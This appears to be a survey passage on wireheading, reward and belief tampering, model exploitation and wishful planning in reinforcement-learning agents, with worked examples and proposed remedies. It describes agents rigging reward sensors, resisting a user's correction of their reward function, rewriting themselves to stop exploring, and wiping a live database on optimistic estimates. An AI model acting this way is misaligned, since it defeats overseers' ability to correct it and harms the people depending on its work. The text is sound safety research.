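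Everitt and colleagues study the same idea in a simple grid world, where an agent should push diamonds into a goal area but can also, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Training a model to predict future observations encourages it to track the real diamonds, because the pictures can come off again. A reward function based on the agent's model instead of its camera input can then ignore the pictures, but only if it interprets the model correctly. Two models might both assign 90 per cent probability to the same fact, while one stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that fits one of them would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. An agent could therefore change its reward by changing how its model stores information, without changing anything in the world.

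An agent with model-based utility would therefore have to corrupt its model, rather than its sensors, to inflate its score. The variable-guessing agent gains nothing from a delusion box as long as it evaluates the future with its present model. If it used a later model instead, it could edit that model to assign probability 1 to every guess being correct, and would score 1 at every step.

### Learning values without bending the evidence

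Writing a good utility function by hand is difficult, so Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn one. In *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function instead of the reward. Everitt and Hutter show that, without a further constraint, the agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would, so it has the same incentive to wirehead.

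One example is a chess player that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It believes there is a two-thirds chance that losing is bad, with a utility of −1, and a one-third chance that losing is good, with a utility of +1. The neutral position has a utility of 0 either way. The player can also rig its reward sensor.

Suppose the player loses on purpose and makes the sensor show 1. Only the hypothesis that losing is good predicts a reward of 1 in a lost position, so the player's learning rule raises the probability of that hypothesis from one-third to 1. The player evaluates losing using the beliefs it will then have, which give losing a value of +1, higher than the value of the neutral position. So it loses the game and rigs the sensor. It ends up with a motivated belief about what is valuable, even though it updates correctly on the evidence it has faked.

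Everitt and Hutter's solution uses two probabilities that the agent already has. B(r | s) is the probability with which it expects to see reward r in state s, taking any rigged sensors into account. C(r | s) is the probability, according to its beliefs about the true utility function, that s really deserves r. The agent may take an action only if, for every state s that might result and every reward r,

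B(r | s) = C(r | s)

When the chess player loses and rigs its sensor, it is certain that it will see a reward of 1, but it believes there is only a one-third probability that a lost position deserves that reward. The two probabilities differ, so the constraint rules out the action. The value of losing is then (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 1 = −1/3, and the player prefers the neutral position.

Under this constraint, the agent's expected belief about the true utility function after an action equals its belief before the action. The agent can still learn from what it sees, but it can't plan to be persuaded of a particular conclusion. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, though seeing milk should. The chess player's trick is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk before your eyes.

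They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose the setting that reported the top reward. The constrained agent was usually left with only the states in which the sensor worked properly.

The result covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires B and C to agree whenever the sensors are sound. To arrange this, a designer would have to find some situations known to be free of tampering. The test can also miss accidental delusion. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes in the neutral chess position because both hypotheses assign 0 there anyway.

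The constraint has a more serious gap for the database agent, because it protects the agent's beliefs about what is valuable, but p is a belief about a fact. An agent that had already lowered p to 0.05 would compare B with C using its corrupted world model, and could find that they agree perfectly.

An agent that learns its values from people may also try to change what those people want. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes judging outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time. If that perspective is an earlier one, the agent gains nothing by persuading people to want whatever is easiest to provide. As in the current-model argument, the agent cannot choose the standard used to evaluate outcomes.

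### Making the agent aware of its own corruption

In their 2018 work, Everitt and Hutter separate two ways of calculating the expected utility of a policy π:

- *self-corruption aware*: the utility to expect if the agent adopts π now, allowing for the possibility that something replaces π later
- *self-corruption unaware*: the utility to expect if the agent follows π now and for ever

Awareness alone does not prevent wireheading. An aware agent that wants a high reward signal will preserve that desire but replace the reward function that produces the signal. Everitt and Hutter therefore combine awareness with what they call simulation optimisation, in which the agent scores imagined futures with its current reward function. Replacing that function would then bring no benefit, and an aware agent would recognise the harm. The agent may still want to falsify its observations, and Everitt and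 Hutter say this combination only partly addresses that problem.

An agent that is aware its reward function could change also protects that function, whether or not it is correct. In another version of the grid world, the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a user corrects it if the agent walks past. The agent can also change the reward function itself by walking onto certain tiles. Everitt and colleagues compare three designs. The first, a standard reward-maximiser, changes its reward function to count both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The second scores the future with its current reward function and is aware of possible changes, so it avoids both the user and the tiles and gathers rocks. The third also scores the future with its current reward function but ignores possible changes, so it walks past the user without resisting correction and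 ends up gathering diamonds, as the designer intended.

If the reward function is fixed and reads the agent's private world model, an aware agent may want to preserve that model, while an unaware agent has no goal of influencing it. Preserving the model rules out belief tampering, but it may also lead the agent to resist further training that would make its predictions more accurate. The unaware agent accepts the training, but it would also delete customer orders if doing so saved disk space. Neither design avoids both weaknesses, and which one matters more depends on whether the designers worry more about accidents or about being unable to correct the agent.

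A realistic agent, which foresees the effects of modifying itself, can even end up preserving an accidental error in its model. To discover that its model is wrong, an agent needs to try actions that look unpromising, and some designs make it do so at random. Everitt and colleagues note that such exploration usually lowers expected utility by the agent's current beliefs. A realistic agent may therefore rewrite itself to stop exploring, and so keep the wrong model.

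Finally, an agent can only be aware of changes that it predicts. The 2016 theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions will modify it and how, and the paper lists relaxing this assumption as an important next step. A real agent would have to learn these facts about itself, and could get them wrong. If the database agent wrongly predicts that deleting the customer orders will leave its estimate at 0.6, it will expect to stop as planned and will delete the file, even though it accounts for every change it foresees.

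## How planning finds the errors in a model

An agent that never tampers with its beliefs can still end up acting on the most optimistic ones, because a search for the highest predicted value favors plans whose value the model overestimates. This effect, called model exploitation, happens without anyone intending it.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who take estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average.

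Let μᵢ be the true worth of plan i and Vᵢ the model's estimate of it, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low but averages μᵢ. The agent chooses plan c, which has the highest estimate. Let b be the plan that is truly best. Since c has the highest estimate, V_c is never below V_b. Taking averages,

E[V_c] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_c]

The chosen plan therefore looks, on average, at least as good as it really is. Its estimated and true values are equal on average only if the errors never affect the choice.

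Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate falls below a value x with probability Φ(x)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single estimate does. Its median is therefore about 2.46, and its mean is about 2.5. If the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, it will on average overestimate that plan's value by about 2.5.

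With three plans the average overestimate is 0.85, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. The curse weakens when one plan is much better than the others. If the true values of three plans are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure from the 0.22 they first published, after finding an error in their simulation.

The same thing happens when researchers select programs by their test scores. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained programs to play a video game and compared them on a fixed set of test games. The program that looked best at an early stage won 45 per cent of those games, but only 34 per cent of games that were not used to choose it.

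Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to lower the estimates before choosing. If the true values of plans are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation τ, and the model's errors have standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

V × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ = 1, an unfamiliar plan that looks worth 5, with σ = 3, is really worth about 0.5. A familiar plan that looks worth 1, with σ = 0.5, is worth 0.8 and is the better choice. An agent that made this correction accurately would avoid the curse. But it would need to know how wrong its model is about each plan, and it is least likely to know this for unfamiliar plans.

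### When the error is about damage

If a model exaggerates the reward for a harmless plan, the agent wastes some effort. The danger comes when the model underestimates damage.

Suppose the database agent can finish its task by wiping any one of several databases, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 that each is live. The model's estimates of these probabilities have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the agent compares 10 databases, the lowest estimate averages about 0.34, so wiping that database looks worth −24 and the agent stops. With 100 databases, the lowest estimate averages about 0.17 and a wipe looks worth −7. With 1,000, it averages about 0.05 and a wipe looks worth +5, so the agent goes ahead, although the true value is −50 in every case. Individual searches vary around these averages, and about one in seven searches over 100 databases would end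 in a wipe.

Overestimating danger does not cause this kind of harm. If the model overestimates the danger of wiping a database, the agent leaves the database alone. Because the search rejects actions that look dangerous, the agent acts on the model's errors about danger only when they make an action look safer than it is.

Some models are also poor at predicting failure in the first place. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, gave a publicly released robot world model 484 action sequences that they had confirmed would fail. The model scored 79 per cent of them as successes, and its scores separated successes from failures no better than chance. They then trained it on altered versions of successful runs, some of which still succeeded and some of which failed. The share of failures it scored as successes fell to 30 per cent, but the share of successes it scored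 as failures rose from about 31 to 38 per cent.

A model that mostly predicts failure isn't necessarily accurate. On another set of tasks, the same released model scored under 3 per cent of failures as successes, but only because it scored nearly everything as a failure.

### Longer searches and longer predictions

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures what happens when an agent searches for longer. It uses released world models that predict, from images, the result of a sequence of actions. A standard planner draws 300 action sequences at random, keeps the 30 whose predicted results come closest to the goal, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. It normally does this 30 times.

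Tian and colleagues tested a planner on 148 problems in which the agent has to get through a door between two rooms, carrying out the current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. Meanwhile, the predicted results kept getting closer to the goal. By round 30, the planner had replaced a working plan with a failing one on 52 per cent of the problems it had solved at some point.

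At round 10, about 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20 only 44 per cent did, which suggests that the planner was mostly choosing candidates whose costs the model underestimated.

Much of the damage came from one mistake in the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, and the planner exploited the resulting error by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82 per cent. Longer search is therefore not always harmful. With longer search, seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost 14 to 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8 per cent.

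Predicting further ahead makes the problem worse in two ways. An agent with four possible actions at each step has 1,024 five-step plans but about a million ten-step plans, so it has more errors to choose from. Each plan's total error also tends to be larger. If every step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error of a five-step plan has a standard deviation of 2.2, and that of a ten-step plan 3.2. Together, these effects raise the expected overestimate of the best-looking plan from about 7 to about 15, if we ignore that plans with steps in common share some errors.

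Real models can do worse, because they base each prediction on their own earlier ones. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to generate video of a robot at work. The difference between generated and real frames, on a standard measure of visual similarity, roughly doubled from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512.

### Policies trained inside a learned game

The classic demonstration of model exploitation is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a version of the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs. They used these recordings to train a world model to imitate the game, then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100.

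In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the imitation from firing during some rounds. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear, but neither tactic worked in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder to find by adding randomness to the model's predictions. They controlled the amount with a setting called temperature and tested each controller in the real game.

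| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game did no better in the real game than a player that moved at random, which scored 210, so they had learned nothing useful. At the best level of randomness, the controller did better in the real game than in the learned one. Too much randomness made the learned game too hard to learn from.

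At the lowest temperature, however, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The controller didn't have to search for this error in the model, so this setting is not a clean example of exploitation.

Kieto's experiments used a much larger game, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers and base. The policy trained only in a learned version of the game, in imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps, and Kieto measured its wins in the real game against the program supplied with the game. Early training runs repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 games on one side of the map, then fell to between zero and eight within a few updates. The learned game gave too much reward for safe play, so the policy was learning to avoid fighting. The collapse was visible in the number of kills and deaths in real games, but not in any measurement from inside the learned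 game, including the reward.

The original model predicted the right number of tower falls in the games it had learned from, but in games played by the final policy it predicted 1.79 times as many as occurred. This made attacking towers look easier than it was. Kieto repaired the model with recent games played by the policy and, in a separate comparison, trained policies from the same starting point in the original and repaired models. Policies trained in the repaired model won 58 per cent of real games, compared with 49 per cent for those trained in the original. The full system, which also kept the policy close to the version that had done best in real games, won 70 per cent.

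Even the repaired model predicted fewer than half of the heroes' real deaths, and the policy's heroes died 3.3 times for every kill they made. One would expect so many deaths from a policy that learned from a model that underestimates damage. Kieto treats the connection as an inference, because no experiment changed that error alone and the policy already played in much the same style before the repairs.

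Jiang and colleagues saw a similar gap with robots. During training, the policy's success rate in the generated videos could keep rising while its real success rate lagged behind. Training in the learned model still raised the average success rate of one physical robot arm from 51 to 80 per cent over three tasks.

A model can also be good at predicting how often policies succeed. *PlayWorld* (2026) predicted success rates that had a correlation of 0.88 with real ones across a range of robot policies. But averages can hide the errors that matter here. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that models with strong correlations could still misrepresent which failures happened, or when.

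### Shorter predictions and newer data

The simplest remedy is to predict fewer steps ahead. The training program starts from a recorded real state, predicts a few steps, updates the policy and starts again from another real state. Kieto notes that agents of this kind typically predict 15 to 20 steps ahead. Jiang and colleagues started some of their predicted runs just before the moment when the robot tended to fail. Without these starting points, the average success rate on two sets of simulated tasks fell from 82.5 to 79.7 per cent.

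An agent that predicts only a short way ahead can't foresee harm that arrives later. If nobody notices a wiped database until a customer complains the next day, a prediction of the next few minutes will show only a finished task. A learned estimate of long-run value can replace the steps the agent doesn't predict, but it has errors of its own.

Another remedy is to keep collecting real data from the current policy. In the same experiments, adding 1,000 runs by the original policy to the world model's training data raised the average only from 75.8 to 77.5 per cent. When the 1,000 runs came from the improved policy instead, the average rose to 82.5 per cent. Collecting such data can take many real trials. Kieto's system played about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. The data can also be too dangerous to collect, for example if an agent would have to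 destroy live databases to find out that its model underestimates the damage.

### Penalties for uncertainty

When collecting new data is impossible, an agent can avoid plans that its model knows little about. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains a policy from a fixed set of records. The usual version first trains an ensemble, meaning several world models that learn from the same records but end up with somewhat different predictions. It then imagines short sequences and replaces the predicted reward at each step with

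r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the predicted reward for taking action a in state s, u(s, a) is the models' uncertainty about the result, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Finally, the method trains the policy on the penalised rewards. Suppose three models predict values of 9, 10 and 11 for one plan, and −10, 12 and 40 for another. The second plan has the higher average, 14 against 10. But if u is the standard deviation of the three values and λ is 1, the first plan scores about 9 after the penalty and the second about −6.

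MOReL, a related method, separates known regions from unknown ones more sharply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MOReL builds a pessimistic version of the environment to discourage the policy from leaving known regions. When the models disagree by more than a set amount, MOReL treats the action as leading to a permanent end state with a large penalty.

If u is at least as large as the model's true error, MOPO's policy will do nearly as well as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that, in practice, u comes from rules of thumb about the ensemble and that nothing ensures it is large enough. If every model has learned from misleading records that a live database is a copy, the models will agree and the penalty will be close to zero. A search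 that maximises penalised reward will then favour plans on which the models agree but are wrong.

Tian and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind in the two-room task, using disagreement among five models. It raised success from 39 to 61 per cent, whereas correcting the data raised it to 82 per cent. They also tried a different check, in which a small network infers from the predicted states which actions would have produced them, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised success to 76 per cent and added little to the planning time. It brought no significant gain to the six planners that had rarely lost a working plan, and some of them did worse with it.

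Ensembles also take more computation, and a large λ makes a policy overly conservative. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when its data include expert examples.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that judges each policy by the worst of its plausible models. The agent begins with a large set of possible world models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable model, then the next, and so on until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level β. It then chooses the policy π with the highest value in whichever of these models is worst for it:

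π = argmax over policies of [ min over plausible models ν of V(π, ν) ]

Suppose the database agent has three models. Under the first, which has a probability of 0.90, the chance that the database is live is 0.02, so a wipe is worth +8. Under the second, which has a probability of 0.08, a wipe is worth −50. Under the third, which has a probability of 0.02, it is worth −90. An agent that averages over the models gets 7.2 − 4 − 1.8 = +1.4 and wipes the database. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 must include the second model, so it values a wipe at −50 and doesn't wipe the database. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first model and wipes the database.

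Pessimism makes a model's errors harder to exploit because a plan must look good in every plausible model. One model has about a 16 per cent chance of overrating a given plan by more than a standard deviation, but if the models' errors are independent, the chance that five models all do so is about 1 in 10,000.

A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a human. The agent samples a world model and a guess about the mentor's policy from its current beliefs. If the value of the mentor's policy in that model exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class, a high enough β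 makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it, even if the designers haven't described the event in advance.

This last guarantee covers only unprecedented events. If the mentor has already wiped a live database, the agent may do so too. The proofs also assume that the true world model is among those the agent considers, which is not the case for a misspecified agent. The full calculation is intractable, so a working system would need an approximation, and the guarantees may not hold for it. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

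### Selected errors and motivated beliefs

In model exploitation, the agent's preferences determine which of its model's many errors it acts on, but they do not change the model, so this is not motivated belief in the strict sense. If the agent stopped wanting to finish its task, its model would still give the same 0.05 probability that the safest-looking of the 1,000 databases is live, so the agent's preferences did not cause the error in that estimate.

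The result can look just like wishful thinking. Someone who reviewed only the plans the agent carried out would find that it repeatedly underestimated the danger, even though all 1,000 estimates were right on average.

An agent can usually correct an overestimate of its chosen plan by evaluating the plan again with a second model whose errors are independent of the first's, because it didn't choose the plan for scoring high under the second model. This check would not help if the same reward had distorted both models during training.

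## How wants get into predictions through inference and training

When an agent exploits its model, its preferences select errors already in the model. Some planning and training methods also let preferences change the predictions themselves, which can happen even when the agent applies Bayes' rule correctly.

### Planning by assuming success

*Planning as inference* turns the choice of an action into a question about probabilities. The agent assumes that it has succeeded and infers which actions probably led to that success. This lets designers reuse the general-purpose tools of probabilistic inference. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) teaches, the agent's model contains an extra "optimality" variable for each step, which is true with probability exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. (The designer first shifts the rewards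 so that none exceeds zero.) The agent then treats all these variables as true. Each *trajectory*, or sequence of states and actions, now has a probability proportional to

P(trajectory) × exp(total reward)

This works well when every action has only one possible result. The possible trajectory with the highest reward becomes the most probable, so the agent can read the best plan off the distribution.

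When results depend on chance, assuming success tells the agent about its luck as well as its actions. If you hear that a friend got rich from a lottery, you can infer that the friend bought a ticket and that the ticket won. The second inference tells you nothing about the next ticket, but the planning agent applies it to the ticket it is about to buy. For an action a in state s, the probability of the next state s' becomes

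P(s' | s, a, success) ∝ P(s' | s, a) × exp(V(s'))

where V(s') is the value of that state. Suppose a ticket has a 1 per cent chance of a prize worth 5 and is otherwise worth 0. Winning gets a weight of 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48 and losing a weight of 0.99 × e⁰ = 0.99. The probability of winning, given success, is therefore

1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99) ≈ 0.60

The agent values the ticket at ln(1.48 + 0.99) ≈ 0.91, although its expected value is 0.05, so it would rate the ticket above a guaranteed payment of 0.8.

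The inferred chance of winning also depends on the prize. It is 2.7 per cent when the prize is worth 1 and 99.6 per cent when the prize is worth 10, although the lottery is otherwise the same. The belief changes with what the agent stands to gain while the evidence stays fixed, so it is a motivated belief in the strict sense.

Assuming success also changes the probabilities of the initial state, so it can distort the agent's beliefs about facts that were settled before it acted. In the database example, the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 that the database is live. Wiping a live database is worth −90 and wiping a copy is worth 10, so the weights are 0.6 × e⁻⁹⁰ for a live database and 0.4 × e¹⁰ for a copy. The agent becomes practically certain that the database is a copy, and values the wipe at about +9.1 instead of −50.

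The size of the distortion depends on a setting called temperature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the value of an uncertain result as τ × ln E[exp(V/τ)], where τ is the temperature, V is the value of each possible result, and E is the average over those results. The calculations above use τ = 1. With τ = 100, the database agent's belief would fall only from 0.6 to 0.36, the wipe would look worth −38, and the agent would stop. It goes ahead with the wipe at any temperature below about 11. Designers lower the temperature to make an agent pursue reward more single-mindedly, but with this kind of inference, a lower temperature also makes the agent more optimistic.

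### Holding the world fixed

Levine's repair is to let the inference revise only the actions. The probabilities of the initial state and of each result stay as they were, and the agent looks for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the success-weighted ones under that restriction. The value of taking action a in state s changes from

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[exp(V(s'))]

to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s')]

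The lottery ticket is now worth 0.05 and the wipe −50. The repaired agent still chooses somewhat at random because the method also rewards varied behaviour, but the randomness affects its actions, not its picture of the world. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed a related correction in 2024. According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), this correction starts from the observation that an agent cannot manipulate the noise in its environment, and turns the inference back into maximising expected reward.

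The repair stops the current goal from changing the predictions, but it doesn't make them accurate. Levine's derivation fixes the probabilities at their true values. A working agent has only learned estimates of them, and a search for good plans can still exploit the errors in those estimates.

A commenter on the online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that human brains make this mistake without correcting it. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to keep playing a video game and also wants to be rested tomorrow has two conflicting predictions. The easiest way to reconcile them is to lower the estimated probability of being tired after staying up, as if the person could control it. The commenter offers this as a hunch and cites no experiment.

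### Asking a policy for a high score

A *return-conditioned policy*, such as Decision Transformer, can make a similar mistake without planning. It learns from records of past behaviour to predict which action somebody took, given the situation and the total reward, or *return*, that followed. The designer then enters a high return, and the agent takes the action the policy predicts.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails in a choice among three actions. One action always returns 1. The other two are gambles, and one of them returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The records contain all three actions equally often. Among records with a return of 1, two-thirds show the safe action and one-third show that gamble. A policy asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and averages

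(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data would not help, because the network already predicts correctly which actions preceded a return of 1. But the records with that return leave out the times the same gamble lost.

Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached would not change the probabilities of the world's responses. Their method, ESPER, groups the recorded trajectories so that knowing a trajectory's group doesn't help predict those responses, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. Winning and losing gambles therefore get the same label, −2.5. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER raised performance from −0.02 to 1.00 on the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. Earlier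 tests had mostly used games and simulated robots with little randomness, which hid the problem.

Suppose that past agents met databases that were live 60 per cent of the time, and wiped half of them at random. Every record with a score of 10 shows a wipe, so a policy asked for 10 will always wipe, and will average −50. If the designer had asked for 0, it would always have stopped. The policy asked for 10 acts as if it were sure that the database is not live, but the network may contain no estimate of p, the probability that the database is live, so it is hard to say that it believes anything false.

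This seems to contradict Russo's proof, in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. *Success conditioning* means training a policy to imitate the actions in trajectories that succeeded, as developers do when they train a language model on its own best answers. It typically fails by changing the policy too little. For example, if two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the original policy picks between them evenly, conditioning raises the success rate only from 50 to 50.005 per cent.

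The theorem holds in the database example too. If success means scoring 10, the past agents succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and the policy that imitates their successes succeeds 40 per cent of the time. But that policy also destroys live databases 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, and its average score falls from −25 to −50. The success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Russo similarly warns that counting every return above some threshold as a success can speed up improvement while departing from the true objective.

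Russo also notes that imitating successful actions cannot re-create the luck that helped them succeed. This problem does not arise when a language model only writes text, because each word it chooses is added to the text, but it can arise when an agent works on somebody's server.

### Diffusion planners

A *diffusion model* learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) uses one to generate whole trajectories, which makes planning almost the same as sampling. The paper proposes this method to address the problem of planners exploiting errors in learned models. The diffusion model generates trajectories like those in its training data, while a second function steers the sampling towards high returns.

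The steering changes the states in the trajectory as well as the actions. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), citing Levine, says researchers have interpreted the steered samples as trajectories conditioned on success. That distribution is too optimistic when results depend on chance. A planner steered this way could generate a trajectory in which the agent wipes the database and nobody complains, because trajectories with complaints score badly.

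Two common precautions limit the damage. The planner fixes the first state of each trajectory to the one it observes. In the closed-loop version that *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) describes, it also carries out only the first action before planning again, so the next plan starts from what actually happened rather than from the hoped-for result. Replanning helps little if the first action wiped the database. Fixing the first state protects only beliefs about what the agent can observe, and it can't directly observe whether the database is live.

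The planner in *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) may add a further source of optimism. It generates several steered trajectories and acts on the one with the highest predicted return, which exposes it to the optimizer's curse. These sources of optimism matter little if the world is predictable. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025), for example, defines its problem in a world where each action has exactly one result, so the planner cannot assume good luck.

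Another commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* calls diffusion planning "entirely made from motivated reasoning" and says it performs pretty well. The commenter suspects that keeping prediction separate from wishing takes constant pressure in any large network that mixes information about observations, actions and outcomes.

### Active inference and the charge of wishful thinking

*Active inference*, a theory of brain function that engineers also use to design agents, represents wants as probabilities from the start. For example, the agent in *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) has no reward function. Its model encodes its preferences as a prior distribution over future observations, and ordinary inference then produces its actions. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) states the underlying rule that the utility of an outcome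 equals the logarithm of its prior probability, and remarks that this seems odd at first. An agent whose preferences are priors would seem to expect whatever it wants.

Defenders reply that the agent keeps its beliefs and desires in separate distributions. *Active Inference* (2026) represents beliefs as a distribution over the hidden states of the world, and desires as a distribution over the observations the agent prefers. To judge a plan u, the agent compares q(x | u), the probability it predicts for each outcome x, with p̂(x), the probability it prefers. Nuijten and colleagues define the "risk" of a plan as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, with q in the place of the true distribution.

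Suppose the database agent values a finished job at 10, a lost database at −90 and stopping at 0, and its preference for each outcome is proportional to the exponential of that value. If it predicts a 60 per cent chance that wiping will lose a live database, wiping has a risk of about 59.3 and stopping about 10.0, so the agent stops. The difference of 49.3 is close to the difference of 50 in expected value. The remainder is a small credit for plans with uncertain outcomes. If the agent's predictions matched its preferences for every plan, every risk would be zero and it could not choose between them.

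The full measure, called *expected free energy*, also penalises plans that would leave the agent with ambiguous observations and favours plans that would teach it about its own model. This gives the agent some motive to look for evidence, which works against wishful thinking.

This reply is convincing as long as the agent calculates its predictions from its model and then leaves them alone. It is weaker if a single process adjusts plans and predictions together. Nuijten and colleagues derive planning from minimising one quantity, the expected free energy plus a "complexity" cost for moving beliefs away from the model. A cost discourages such movement but does not forbid it. In the simplest case, where the agent observes states fully and has no model parameters left to learn, minimising that sum over the predictions as well gives

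q(x | u) ∝ √( p(x | u) × p̂(x) )

where p(x | u) is what the model predicts. In the lottery, this would raise the chance of winning from 1 to about 55 per cent. So writing down two distributions is not enough, and the designer must also prevent the preferred one from pulling on the predicted one, as Levine's repair does.

Commenters on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* disagree about whether every goal-directed system has to predict success. A control engineer argues that an ideal temperature controller always predicts the target temperature, since it would add heat if it predicted a lower one. Another commenter objects that a controller that chooses by prediction needs a separate prediction for each heater setting, and these can't all equal the target. The two claims are compatible. Once the controller has chosen the right setting, it should predict the target temperature because that setting will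 produce it. This prediction will be wrong if the heater is too weak to reach the target and the controller's model leaves out that limit.

### Models trained to be useful

Wants can also enter when a model is first trained. The usual training rewards a model for predicting what happens next. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should spend it on what planning needs. They call two models *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions if, for every policy and every function v in those sets, both models give the same result in every state for

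E[ r + γ × v(s') ]

where r is the immediate reward and γ is a discount on the future. The models need not agree about anything else. In the database example, a model that predicts moderate damage worth −50 from every wipe is value equivalent to the truth, which is a 60 per cent chance of −90 and a 40 per cent chance of 10. It misdescribes every database, but an agent that uses it will correctly stop.

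Adding policies and value functions rules out more models. If all possible ones are included, only the true model is left, provided the designer's class of models contains it. Grimm and colleagues also show that in a limited class, the model that best predicts what happens next may give wrong values even when another model in the class would give the right ones. They count DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero among the successes of this approach.

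Value equivalence can hide harms that the reward leaves out, though it doesn't favour pleasant predictions, because the model has to get average values right, including bad ones. If the reward has no penalty for lost data, for example, the model need not distinguish live databases from copies. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the ability to ignore details unrelated to the task as a benefit of these models, and for most details it is. But if a designer later adds a rule against destroying live databases, the model may be unable to identify them.

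### Models trained to be optimistic

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train a model and a policy towards the same objective, which is to produce trajectories that look realistic and earn high returns. In a world with chance, the model that does best by this standard is not the accurate one. It gives each trajectory τ the probability

q*(τ) = P(τ) × R(τ) / (average return)

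where P(τ) is the true probability and R(τ) is the return, which must be positive. The model therefore makes lucky trajectories likelier than they are.

Eysenbach and colleagues tried this on a 10 × 10 grid where noise pushed the agent to neighbouring squares with equal probability. In the learned model, the noise pushed the agent towards the goal. Even so, the agent solved the real task faster than one that learned from a correct model.

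One way to prevent overestimates is to add ln(p/q) to the policy's reward, where p is the true probability of a transition and q is the model's. This term is negative when the model assigns a transition too high a probability. The corrected score provably never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return.

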